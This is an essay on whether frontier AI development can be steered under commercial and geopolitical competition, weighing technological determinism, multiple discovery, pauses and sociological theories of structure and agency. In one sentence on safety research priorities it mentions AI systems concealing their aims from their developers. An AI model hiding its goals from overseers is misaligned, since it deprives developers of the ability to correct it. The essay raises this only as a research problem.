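# Steering AI development under competition and self-reinforcing progress

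## What steering AI development would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building the next ones. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as drafting a contract, writing software or operating a computer, while most earlier AI systems handled only one. A handful of companies build frontier models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and a few others in China. As the models have improved and begun to help build their successors, people have come to disagree about whether anyone can deliberately change the course of this development, or whether competition and the technology itself have already determined it.

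The term "frontier" has no agreed definition, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes after comparing several. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which date from a 2024 summit in Seoul, define it as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, so a model can stop qualifying when better ones appear, even if it hasn't changed. Regulators often prefer a fixed number, usually an amount of compute, which is the processing power used to train and run a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one elementary addition or multiplication. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) cites the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A laptop performing a trillion operations a second would take more than 300,000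 years to reach that threshold.

### Training runs and the reasons for the race

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. Training sets the weights by running a program that feeds the network an example, measures how far its output is from the target, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

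The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote to inform governments, describes the stages of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but unrefined outputs. Post-training refines it, partly with worked examples and partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the right answer to a sum. A "training run" is one pass through such a process, and people in the industry usually use the term for pre-training.

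The cost of training runs has risen quickly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI of about $50,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. The resources needed to develop a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. The expense matters for steering because a project that needs a warehouse of rare chips is easier to find and restrain than one that needs only a clever programmer. However, since early 2025 more of the improvement has come from post-training and from extra compute when systems are used, so a rule that covered only pre-training would leave those routes open.

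Companies compete because customers and investors favor the strongest models, and because they need to pay for the next training run. Even the companies that call for slower progress are raising money to continue. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026) reported that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a stock-market listing and that xAI had raised $20 billion to expand. States compete because they expect AI to bring wealth and military strength, and because they fear what a rival would do with it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and described its government as an autocracy that runs a high-tech surveillance state. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026) quotes President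 Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which interpreted an American proposal for a slowdown as a scheme to hold China back.

### What there is to steer

Asking whether AI can be steered raises several questions, which may have different answers. For example, someone might change how fast capabilities grow but fail entirely to change which ones arrive.

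The pace of development gets the most attention. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives two reasons for slowing down. First, people learn whether a technology is harmful by watching it spread, and if it spreads slowly, they can learn this before much is at stake. Second, a slower pace leaves time for repair. In the paper's model, laws and technical fixes can make a harmful technology safe, but this happens more slowly, or at least no faster, when the technology already operates at large scale. A month of repair work may therefore achieve more early than late.

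Direction concerns the kinds of system that companies build. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, contrast AI agents that take over whole jobs with tools that assist a human worker, and argue that the agents will prevail because they are worth more. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism* (2025), replies that societies can favour some technologies over others and get the ones they favour. Part of the disagreement is over how many workable paths there are to choose from. *No True Scotland*, an essay on the criticalmaas blog, collects cases in which premodern societies took surprisingly different technical paths, and infers that there are more paths than people tend to assume, though it is unclear how much premodern cases reveal about modern industry.

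Order is a matter of what comes before what, and above all of whether safeguards exist before the capabilities that need them. The usual name for a policy of this kind is differential technological development. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes it as delaying the risky technologies while investing in research that makes them safer, and warns that the necessary coordination may be hard to get. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the timing problem into symbols. Let τ_AI be the typical interval between important capability changes reaching users, and τ_response the time that people need to assess such a change and respond adequately. Trouble is possible when

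τ_AI < τ_response.

If important changes arrive every three months and a proper response takes six, the second change arrives before the response to the first is finished. This delay doesn't necessarily leave new behaviour uncontrolled, because existing restrictions may already cover it, or a developer may hold the model back until the controls are ready. The gap between capability and control widens only if capability grows faster than control, which depends on the size of each step as well as its timing. If responses become fast enough, each can be finished before the next change arrives, without slowing development.

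Who builds AI systems is a separate matter. Amodei supports restricting the sale of advanced chips to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) reports. These restrictions aim to keep frontier AI development in American and allied hands, and they could succeed completely without changing the systems themselves. How much this matters depends on how differently the various builders would behave, and Amodei listed AI companies among the sources of risk in the remarks that Axios reported.

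Steering can also mean deciding whether anyone builds a given capability at all. Banning a capability demands far more than slowing development. A slowdown can do some good even if some developers ignore it, because most of the work still goes slower. But a ban fails the first time anyone builds the capability, so it has to bind everyone who is able to build it, for as long as they are able to.

Across these dimensions, an intervention may delay a development, redirect it or prevent it entirely. Redirection means that developers build something different, or build the same thing with different safeguards or under different control. Arguments about AI often fail to distinguish these outcomes. Barnett and colleagues, for instance, accept that societies may manage to delay or regulate a technology with large and immediate advantages, and deny only that they can forgo it. A successful delay is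 therefore consistent with their claim, and regulation may still be useful even where a ban has failed.

### When an intervention counts as steering

An intervention steers AI development if it moves the outcome in the intended direction, compared with what would have happened without it, and the difference lasts.

Comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise (the counterfactual) is difficult because nobody observes the counterfactual. A company that announces a pause while waiting for delayed chips has given up nothing. A law requiring tests that every developer already runs may be useful insurance, but it has not yet changed anyone's behaviour.

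The intended direction also matters, because slowing AI development can raise the risk of catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models rules that slow development so that safety research can catch up, including a ceiling on risk. When the paper assumes that safety research is only a quarter as productive as in its main estimate, the ceiling raises the overall chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points. Slowing down can lower the monthly risk but prolong the dangerous period. With made-up numbers, ten months at a 2% monthly risk of disaster add up to a total risk of about 18%, while twenty months at 1.5% add up to about 26%. The paper's figure depends on its assumptions, and different ones can reverse the effect, so it is not an argument against slowing down in general.

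There is no natural cut-off for how long a difference must last to count as steering, but it should at least outlive the intervention that made it. This requirement matters most for delay, which counts as steering when something done in the extra time lasts after the delay ends. If a capability arrives a year late in an otherwise unchanged world, people may benefit from the year without it, but development then carries on as before. The delay changes what happens afterwards if laboratories use the year to learn to control such systems, or a legislature uses it to set up a competent inspectorate.

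In November 2026, for example, Anthropic put off the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (the fit between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend), as Common Dreams (2026) reported. This was a real sacrifice, but *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, noted that Google had released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. If Google and OpenAI keep to their schedules, the best model in the world on any given day next year may be about as capable as it would have been without the pause, but made by a different company. Anthropic might also make up the lost weeks later. The pause could therefore easily fail the test on the pace of the frontier. It could still pass on order, if the delayed model is harder to steal and better behaved than it would have been and the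 company keeps up the practices that made it so. Pre-training had not begun at the start of December, and nobody could yet know whether the pause would meet those conditions.

Signing a statement is even further from changing an outcome. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development. The signing itself did not slow any training run. The statement may still lead to a change in how AI is developed, but until it does, it is evidence only of what the signatories want.

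### Structure, agency and feedback

The dispute draws on two ways of explaining why societies change. A structural account explains events by incentives, positions and constraints that would move almost anyone in the same place. If every baker in a town raises prices after the cost of flour doubles, we can explain the increase without knowing anything about the bakers. *Pacing the Frontier* makes the structural claim that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. On such an account, replacing the head of one AI company with somebody more cautious would make little difference, because the new head would face the same rivals and investors. Change would still be possible, but efforts to bring it about should focus on the incentives.

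An agential account explains events by the choices of particular people or groups who could have chosen otherwise. For example, explaining why one baker keeps her old price requires knowing about her loyalty to her customers. Amodei reasons this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that how dangerous AI turns out to be depends largely on what its builders and the societies around them decide to do. The agent could also be humanity as a whole. In a LessWrong post, Jan Kulveit objects to Barnett and colleagues that humanity, though poorly coordinated now, could become better at acting as one, and that a civilisation which managed this could choose among technologies. His argument leaves open whether the coordination would come in time.

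Positive feedback complicates both kinds of account. It is a process whose output strengthens its own cause, whether or not the result is good. For example, when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up a faint sound, the amplifier makes it louder, and the loudspeaker sends it back to the microphone, until the room fills with a howl. The sound dies away if each trip round the loop returns it fainter, but a slight increase in volume can make it return louder each time and grow until the equipment reaches its limit. AI development contains such a loop to the extent that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that models already produce most of the code at major AI companies. The strength of the whole loop remains an open question, since progress requires more than code.

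### Three positions

Barnett and colleagues argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have roughly settled which technologies humanity will develop and in what order. They think barriers can delay these technologies but not prevent them.

Amodei believes that companies and governments can make the risks of AI very small by changing the pace of development and the safeguards around it. He considers stopping or pausing development infeasible, and also undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

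Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar treat a halt as something legislation can achieve. According to Common Dreams, the bill they introduced in September 2026 would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place.

Barnett and colleagues disagree with Amodei mainly about whether anything done during a delay affects what follows. Amodei and the two legislators disagree about whether a stop could hold, and the answer may depend on who is included in the "pause". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), observes that the worry about authoritarian states counts against a pause by Anthropic or the United States alone, but has much less force against one that China joined. He would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite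 pause that included all the relevant parties. People can agree on whether such a pause is desirable while disagreeing about whether it is possible. Similarly, Barnett and colleagues welcome full automation and think it inevitable, but the claim that it is inevitable would need its own defence even if everyone shared their enthusiasm.

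## The argument that technology takes its own course

Technological determinism is a family of views in which technology develops largely independently of human choices and shapes the societies that use it. Few scholars accept the label. Allan Dafoe, who wrote his thesis on the subject, was leading work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind when the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed him in February 2025. He recalled his department at Cornell telling him that nobody serious held the view. In October 2025, Barnett and colleagues defended a strong form of determinism without using the name.

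The three founded Mechanize, a startup that sells AI companies simulated tasks for training models to do human work, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. They therefore gain if readers come to think that resisting automation is pointless. This is a good reason to check their examples, but it doesn't affect how strong their argument is.

### The premises

The essay doesn't number its steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

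1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, and nobody chose these dependencies.
2. Once the prerequisites for a technology exist, somebody soon invents it, and often several people do so independently.
3. Isolated societies with similar problems arrive at similar technologies, so there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
4. Therefore physical constraints and economic incentives largely settle which technologies humanity develops and in what order.
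5. When a technology gives its adopters a large and quick advantage that nothing else can provide, attempts to forgo it fail.
6. AI that replaces human workers entirely would give such an advantage, and a larger one than AI that assists them.
7. Therefore people will build AI that replaces human workers, and its opponents can only delay it.

The first premise is hard to deny. Nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses. But such dependencies rule out only some orders of invention and leave many possible. Microscopes also need lenses, for example, and this doesn't determine which of the two instruments comes first or how much time passes between them.

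For the sixth premise, Barnett and colleagues compare two ways of cleaning rooms. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They expect the same reasoning to apply to nearly every job. This is a forecast about what machines will be able to do and at what cost, which the history of technology can support only indirectly.

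The fifth premise is harder to test than it looks. Barnett and colleagues set aside nuclear power because coal and gas can do the same work, and human cloning because its benefits would take decades to arrive. They count nuclear weapons and encryption as the real tests. These distinctions are reasonable, but if a society gives up a technology, a defender of the premise can always reply that its advantages must have been too small or too slow. The premise can be tested only if somebody estimates a technology's advantages before finding out whether society gave it up.

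### Independent inventors and isolated societies

The evidence for the second premise is a set of coincidences in the timing of inventions. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found the method now used to produce the world's aluminium, without knowing of each other. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones at the same patent office.

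Barnett and colleagues rely here on the sociologist Robert Merton, who proposed in 1961 that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning discoveries that several people would make independently. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives the example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose results remained unknown after his death until other people rediscovered them. In Merton's view, the discovery made only once is the one that needs a special explanation. *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) includes critics' objections that the theory does not account for such discoveries and fits some cases much better than others. A supporter can answer that publication stops other people from looking, so the second discovery never happens. This is often true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

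Merton (1963) argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. The second condition matters a great deal for steering. Historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many people tried and failed, so nobody knows how many investigators it takes. Arguing against funders who wanted to avoid duplicated research, Merton warned that if they supported only one or two teams, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval".

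A simple calculation shows what the condition implies. Suppose that n teams work independently on a soluble problem and that each has a probability p of solving it in any given year. The probability that at least one team succeeds within t years is

1 − (1 − p)^(nt).

If each team has a 10% chance of finding a solution in any given year, twenty teams have an 88% chance of producing one in the first year, while three teams have a 27% chance. Over ten years, the three teams' chance rises to 96%. Reducing the number of investigators can therefore postpone a discovery by years, but it probably won't prevent the discovery as long as a few people keep working. The numbers are invented, but they show how Merton's evidence can support both the claim that restraint can delay a discovery and the claim that it can do no more than that. In frontier AI, the outcome may depend unusually heavily on whether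 a few teams keep working, because few organisations can pay for a large training run.

Merton's account also leaves some room for individuals. He regarded a scientific genius as equivalent to a considerable number of lesser scientists, who would together make the same discoveries eventually. The absence of a genius would slow a field down but not stop it. He also noted that other scientists often overlook a published discovery until somebody makes it again, so an invention may go unused for a long time.

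The essay's evidence from AI concerns timing. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model at the level of GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe explains why such intervals might be short. Researchers knew how to train neural networks long before the method had much effect, because they had to wait for computing to become cheap. Once any doctoral student could afford to experiment, somebody was likely to make the next breakthrough soon. On this reasoning, a breakthrough becomes possible when compute becomes affordable, and is unlikely to be delayed much longer once enough people can try the idea.

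The third premise rests on weaker evidence. Barnett and colleagues observe that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated agriculture, gridded cities, currency, the number zero, hereditary nobles and tax officials, after more than 10,000 years of separation. But one can always find similarities by choosing them afterwards, and some of these weren't independent inventions. Spain got its zero from India through Arabic mathematics. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on clay figurines, but nobody there used wheeled carts. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia more than two thousand years before it appeared in Mesoamerica. The comparison supports convergence on broad kinds of technology over thousands of years, but much less so on dates or details. The differences that remained in 1519, such as steel and ocean-going ships, helped the Spanish conquer the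 Aztecs.

### Bostrom's conjecture and its condition

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) makes a more careful claim about where technology will end up. His "technological completion conjecture" is that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasons that even if nobody funds a line of research, general progress in instruments and understanding may make it so easy that a tiny effort succeeds, or may open an indirect route to the same result.

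Bostrom presents this as a conjecture and describes two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach, however long people tried. Or people might never develop some technology that they could have developed, even though research in general continues. A successful permanent ban on one kind of AI would be an example. One can also accept the conjecture but doubt that its condition will hold, since a catastrophe or a worldwide decision could end development.

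The conjecture gives no dates, and it is consistent with a century's delay or a very different order of invention. Bostrom allows that in a rerun of history the Industrial Revolution might have happened at another time and place, or not at all. He adds that the results of obtaining every capability may depend on the order in which they arrive, on laws and culture, and on the choices of individuals and institutions, and that people need not use a capability just because they have it. He also notes that the distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. For example, it may be impossible to know where a traveller will be after one hour, yet easy to know that she will have arrived after five. Barnett and colleagues make a claim about the path of technological development as well as its end point, so Bostrom's conjecture is not enough to support their claim.

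### Competition as the mechanism

Neither multiple discovery nor the conjecture explains why a society that dislikes a technology would have to adopt it. Dafoe tried to explain this in his thesis and in a 2015 paper. In the interview, he describes the dispute he was entering. Writers from the 1960s to the 1980s, such as Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul, had treated technology as almost an independent force. The social constructivists who followed them studied inventions in detail and found people with competing visions, many dead ends and no predetermined result. The bicycle, for instance, did not have to look the way it does. Many constructivists concluded that determinism was simply wrong.

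Dafoe thinks "technological determinism" covers several claims, which have different consequences for anyone who wants to steer technology. One is that people can pursue political aims through design, which he calls technological politics. For example, the straight boulevards of Paris made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. If this claim is right, design decisions are a means of steering, and the people who make them first have the most influence.

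Technological momentum is the tendency of a large system to continue because people have already invested in it. Once a city has spread out around the car, giving it a dense, walkable centre is expensive. Because of momentum, early decisions shape a system more than late ones do. However, Dafoe suspects that scholars have exaggerated this effect. He thinks many technologies that seem to have won by an early accident would have won anyway because they worked better or cost less.

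In Winner's account of unintended consequences, societies adopt one invention after another without foreseeing the effects, and end up somewhere that nobody planned and no underlying logic determined. Such a society doesn't control its technology, but its future isn't predetermined either.

The remaining claims concern long trends, such as growth in the energy that civilisations use or in the number of transistors on a chip. Dafoe observes that scholars who study these trends tend to reach determinist conclusions, while those who study particular laboratories and decisions tend to reach constructivist ones. He takes this as a sign that each group may be right at its own scale. Competition and usefulness may explain most of what happens across whole civilisations over centuries, while individual choices may explain most of what happens within one project over a few years. He compares this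 to the study of water. Wind and falling stones explain ripples, but the Moon raises the sea, and somebody who studied only ripples might wrongly dismiss the Moon's effect.

Dafoe explains the long trends by military-economic adaptationism, the thesis that military and economic competition selects which technologies and social forms survive. In his words, technology opens the door and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A new technology makes new ways of living possible, and at first any group can ignore it. Then one group uses it in a way that increases its wealth or military strength. Its neighbours now face a stronger rival for the same customers, resources or territory, and they can either adopt the technology too or gradually lose what they have to that group. Over time, the surviving societies come to resemble one another in whatever respects affect success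 in competition, whether or not their members wanted this.

Several kinds of selection operate at once. Tastes and local customs decide small matters. To spread widely, an art form or a way of farming also needs resources, so it has to survive economic competition. A society that succeeds economically must still be able to defend itself. In Dafoe's account, the highest level is the natural environment, which can ruin a society that has beaten all its rivals.

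Defeats can be rare because people anticipate and avoid them. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid learning from a crash, and governments reform when they fear a war that may never happen. This anticipation makes the thesis harder to test. When a government modernises its army in peacetime, a constructivist can attribute the change to nationalism, while Dafoe can attribute it to competition that the government has learned to expect.

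Dafoe therefore looked for a society that had resisted the pressure for a long time, and chose Japan. The Tokugawa shogunate kept the country largely closed for more than two centuries. Dafoe recounts that it gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan lost the technology. This overstates the loss, since villagers kept many guns for hunting and protecting crops, but military firearms did stagnate. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived from the United States with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and said he would return with more ships. Within about fifteen years a revolution had replaced the shogunate, and the new rulers were sending people abroad to learn Western industry.

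The case fits the thesis well, but Dafoe chose it for its clarity, and one clear case can't establish how often competition overrides restraint. The shogunate's restraint lasted about eight generations because the sea kept stronger rivals at a distance. AI companies have no such protection, because a rival's model can reach their customers on the day it is released.

Dafoe's thesis and the Mechanize essay both reach determinist conclusions, but for different reasons. The essay holds that physics and economic incentives fix technology's course. Dafoe attributes the pressure to competition, which can weaken, and he says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. He argues that if the great powers could coordinate on AI, they could limit its use to where it was safe, even without fully solving alignment. Whether they can coordinate is a separate question, and the laws of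 nature don't determine the answer.

### When, by whom and with what safeguards

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right about what humanity will eventually build, their own example suggests that the date is partly open. By their estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years after a model like it became affordable. Two years is almost immediate in the history of civilisation, but it is a long time for a legislature, and many proposals for slowing AI ask for no more. Their claim that technologies arrive in "roughly the same order" may be accurate over centuries and still leave room for every change a government could hope to make.

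Convergence is even weaker evidence of who will end up owning a technology. Bell's application was the fifth the patent office recorded that day in 1876, and Gray's filing was the thirty-ninth. The telephone would have arrived either way, but a few hours may have helped decide that Bell received the patent.

Safeguards differ from capabilities because competition does not always reward them. If Dafoe's mechanism is correct, it selects for features that help their owners win, while people remain free to choose features that make no difference to winning. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which people could have invented before the car because it requires no engine. The car's usefulness did not require the seatbelt to come decades later.

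Some AI safeguards have commercial value and may arrive without any special effort. Researchers worried about safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, and chatbots turned out to need something like it to be good products. Dafoe suggests that without this work the market might have produced an equivalent perhaps two years later. He concludes that people who care about safety should look for problems that companies have little reason to solve in time, such as AI systems that conceal their aims from their developers. He also doubts that people can often change the order of inventions on purpose. They would have to find two workable paths, which is knowledge that businesses pay a lot for, and then predict where each leads.

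These points affect how much a delay is worth. Suppose that a dangerous capability is four years away and the safeguard against it needs six years of work, so people would be exposed for two years. Delaying the capability by two years removes that exposure if safety research continues at full speed. If researchers can work only half as fast during the delay, because the systems they need to study don't exist yet, it removes one year of exposure. In both cases people eventually get the same capability, but they spend less time unprotected.

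Barnett and colleagues could reply that delay also harms people, since they expect full automation to bring medical cures that might greatly extend billions of lives. This is a serious objection to delay, but it fits poorly with the idea that choices hardly matter. It assumes that people can influence when AI arrives and that a few years' difference is important. Someone who expects earlier AI to do great harm can use the same reasoning to argue for slowing down.

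### Single decisions

Another reply to determinism is that a few people at a few moments have an enormous effect on history. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Vasili Arkhipov refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo from a Soviet submarine. If influence is this concentrated, one decision can greatly change what happens to the world, and uncertainty about the future should grow as such decisions accumulate.

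The two officers may have prevented a nuclear war, but their decisions are poor evidence that anyone can redirect a technology while research continues. A nuclear war could have ended technological development for a long time, which would have made the condition in Bostrom's conjecture false, but it would not have led humanity to invent different machines. The weapons also remained in place after both men made their choices.

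Single events can also be important without their effects accumulating. A marble pushed off the top of a hill may end up anywhere, but a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom however hard it is pushed. Dafoe mentions that West Germany and Japan returned to something like their pre-war paths of economic growth soon after the devastation of the Second World War, which looks more like the bowl. Whether AI development is closer to the hill or the bowl probably depends on which feature of it is being considered. Competition may restore the general level of capability after a disturbance, but it is less clear what would restore a particular safety practice or company's lead.

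A better argument is that the same invention can have very different effects in different social settings. Chinese printers used movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but their script had thousands of characters, which made the type expensive to cast and sort, and movable type had its great effects first in Europe. A determinist can still point out that printing with movable type eventually spread through most of the world.

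Dafoe doesn't think the long trends make individuals unimportant. He told 80,000 Hours that much depends on the ideas and character of the people present at pivotal moments, and gave this as a reason for joining an AI company. His position is consistent because he expects choice to matter most at a small scale, and a handful of companies making decisions over several years is small by historical standards. It would become less consistent if AI sped up competition so much that pressures that once took generations to have an effect did so within a few years.

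### The effect of believing it

Critics of determinism suspect that predictions about technology can help bring about what they predict, just as a bank can fail because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Legislators who believe that nobody can restrain AI will not try, companies that expect their rivals to build a system will hurry to build it first, and the result then seems to confirm that restraint was never possible.

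The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, argues that the prevailing "common sense" about AI makes its current course appear inevitable. In particular, it says industry has used talk of an arms race between the United States and China to resist regulation since the mid-2010s. Opponents used the arms-race argument against a federal data-protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. This is good evidence that companies find the argument useful, but weaker evidence that it decided the outcome, since technology bills fail in Congress for many other reasons.

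Another objection to technological determinism is that it is antidemocratic. Dotson (2015, *Engaging Science, Technology, and Society*) notes that scholars have long recognised this slant, and examines how citizens come to see certain technologies as obligatory. If a technology is unavoidable, voters have nothing to decide, and the engineers and investors who manage its arrival make the remaining decisions.

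Dafoe answers that people who want to change history need an accurate model of what is possible. They will waste their effort if they put it where competition will cancel it out, and an encouraging but false belief about their freedom to choose does not help them. The Tokugawa rulers did not think the spread of firearms was inevitable, but their confidence did not keep Perry's ships away. The belief that technology takes its own course can also be convenient for companies and still be true.

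The strength of each side's argument depends on what is supposed to be inevitable. Public optimism could not have produced telescopes before lenses, and it cannot remove any limit that physics sets on AI. But the fifth premise, that attempts to forgo a powerful technology will fail, is a prediction about what governments and companies will do. They decide partly by guessing what their rivals will do, so a widespread belief that every rival will go ahead can make these attempts more likely to fail.

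## Structure and agency in explanations of social change

If AI companies hurry partly because each expects the others to, their own behaviour keeps the race going. But no company can end the race simply by changing its mind. Social theorists have argued for decades about how to describe pressures that people create together and then have to live with.

### Structures that people reproduce

The best-known answer comes from the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, in *The Constitution of Society* (1984). He defines structure as rules and resources. The rules include unwritten knowledge of how to do everyday things, such as queue or bargain. The resources are control over material things and the ability to coordinate other people. Giddens argues that structure is both the means and the result of people's actions, which he calls the duality of structure.

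Money is a simple example. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote because she expects her suppliers to accept it, and by accepting it she gives her customers a reason to expect the same. If everybody stopped accepting banknotes, they would no longer be money. The arrangement limits her, since she can't pay with notes she designed herself, but it also lets her trade with strangers.

Giddens calls the process structuration to stress that people have to keep doing it. He accepts that social life is often predictable, and says people make it so through their routines. He also argues that ordinary people can learn about any social mechanism a sociologist discovers and take it into account when they act. For this reason, he expects no universal laws in social science. He treats the self-fulfilling prediction as only one case of people acting on such knowledge. People who read that AI companies will always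 race may respond by racing, but they may also look for a way out.

The theory makes structures sound easier to change than they are. Margaret Archer, another British sociologist, objected that Giddens had merged structure and agency so thoroughly that nobody could study how one affects the other. Dépelteau (2008) places her in a long list of critics of such general principles. Her alternative separates structure and agency in time. A structure exists before the actions that change it, and the changed structure exists after them. Each cycle of change begins with conditioning, in which people inherit a situation that others made. Interaction follows, as they pursue their aims within it. The cycle ends in elaboration, when their actions produce a new situation, often one that nobody intended, from which the next cycle begins.

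Archer's example was a literacy campaign like Cuba's, in which people who can read teach people who can't. If each reader teaches one person a year, a country where 25% of people can read needs two years to reach everyone, while one where 5% can read needs about five. The people running the campaign didn't choose the starting percentage, but it limits how fast even a very determined government can succeed.

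Giddens could correctly reply that the past matters here only through what living people know and own. Archer's distinction is still more useful for steering AI development, because it separates what people can change quickly from what they can't. Companies could revise their expectations about one another within a week, but a chip factory takes years to build.

### Old rules in new settings

Archer's cycle leaves open how people who grew up inside a structure do anything new. The American historian William Sewell, in *A Theory of Structure* (1992), complained that social scientists tend to treat structures like the girders of a building, and then have to explain change by causes outside them. He wanted to explain how structures could produce change by operating normally.

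Sewell divides a structure into schemas, which are procedures and assumptions, and resources, which give people power. Each sustains the other. A factory, for example, embodies ideas about private property, and the profits it earns give people reasons to keep those ideas. But schemas are transposable, meaning people can apply them outside the setting where they learned them. Sewell defines agency partly as the capacity to do this, and says that everyone has it, because knowing a rule means being able to use it in unfamiliar cases.

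For example, American test pilots began using written checklists after a prototype bomber crashed in 1935 because its crew had forgotten to release a lock on the controls. Decades later, surgeons adopted checklists for operations. In an early trial at eight hospitals, deaths fell by almost half, but a later study of about a hundred hospitals in Ontario found no significant fall. Sewell's theory allows for this, since he argues that nobody can be sure what a schema will yield in a new place. People keep and spread a schema if it yields a lot, but may change it or let it lapse if it yields little.

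Change is also possible because people can carry ideas between the many structures they belong to, such as families, churches and markets, and because they can interpret the same resource in different ways. Sewell takes from Marx the observation that a factory embodies private ownership, but its workers can also learn from it that production is a collective activity.

Some structures nevertheless last for centuries, and Sewell explains this by their depth, meaning how far people take them for granted. Governments have great power, but everyone can see it, so people fight over it and often change it. Capitalism combines great power with depth. Its core procedure is to turn useful things into things for sale, which people can do with almost anything. Even failures reinforce capitalism, because when a firm closes, its rivals can buy its equipment cheaply and serve its former customers. The same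 would probably happen if one AI company closed for reasons of conscience, because its competitors would want its chips, staff and customers.

### From the market to the manager and back

In *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), the American sociologist James Coleman set out a diagram that can be used to check whether an explanation of this kind is complete. Its upper level contains facts about a whole society or market, and its lower level contains facts about individuals. Coleman thought an arrow straight across the top, from one large-scale fact to another, explained little. A full explanation goes down from the large-scale condition to an individual's situation, across to the individual's action, and back up from many people's actions to a large-scale result.

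Take the claim that competition for market share makes an industry less safe. Suppose six companies are about to release similar products, and each manager must decide how many weeks to test hers.

First, the market influences the manager. Customers buy from whichever company releases first, so she expects to lose $3 million in sales for each week of testing.

The second goes from her situation to her choice. Testing also saves the company money by preventing recalls and lawsuits. The first week saves $8 million, the second $4 million, the third $2 million and the fourth $1 million. She stops after two weeks, because a third would cost more than it saved. If customers were more loyal and a week's delay cost only $500,000, she would test for all four weeks.

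The third arrow leads back up to the industry. If the other five managers face the same figures, all six companies test for two weeks. The average of what the companies do is a reasonable measure of the industry's safety if a faulty product harms only its buyers. But if one faulty product can harm everybody, the least careful company determines how safe the public is.

The numbers are invented, but the exercise shows where the claim could fail. Managers might not know what a delay costs them, or they might care about something besides profit. A regulator might also keep the worst product off the market, so that careless choices don't make the whole industry dangerous. An explanation that went directly from competition to safety would leave out all of these possibilities.

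### Leaders who died in office

How much an individual contributes to an outcome is partly an empirical question. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested whether national leaders affect economic growth. The historian Thomas Carlyle had thought that a few great individuals largely determine history, Tolstoy that famous leaders control almost nothing, and the sociologist Max Weber that leaders matter when institutions are weak.

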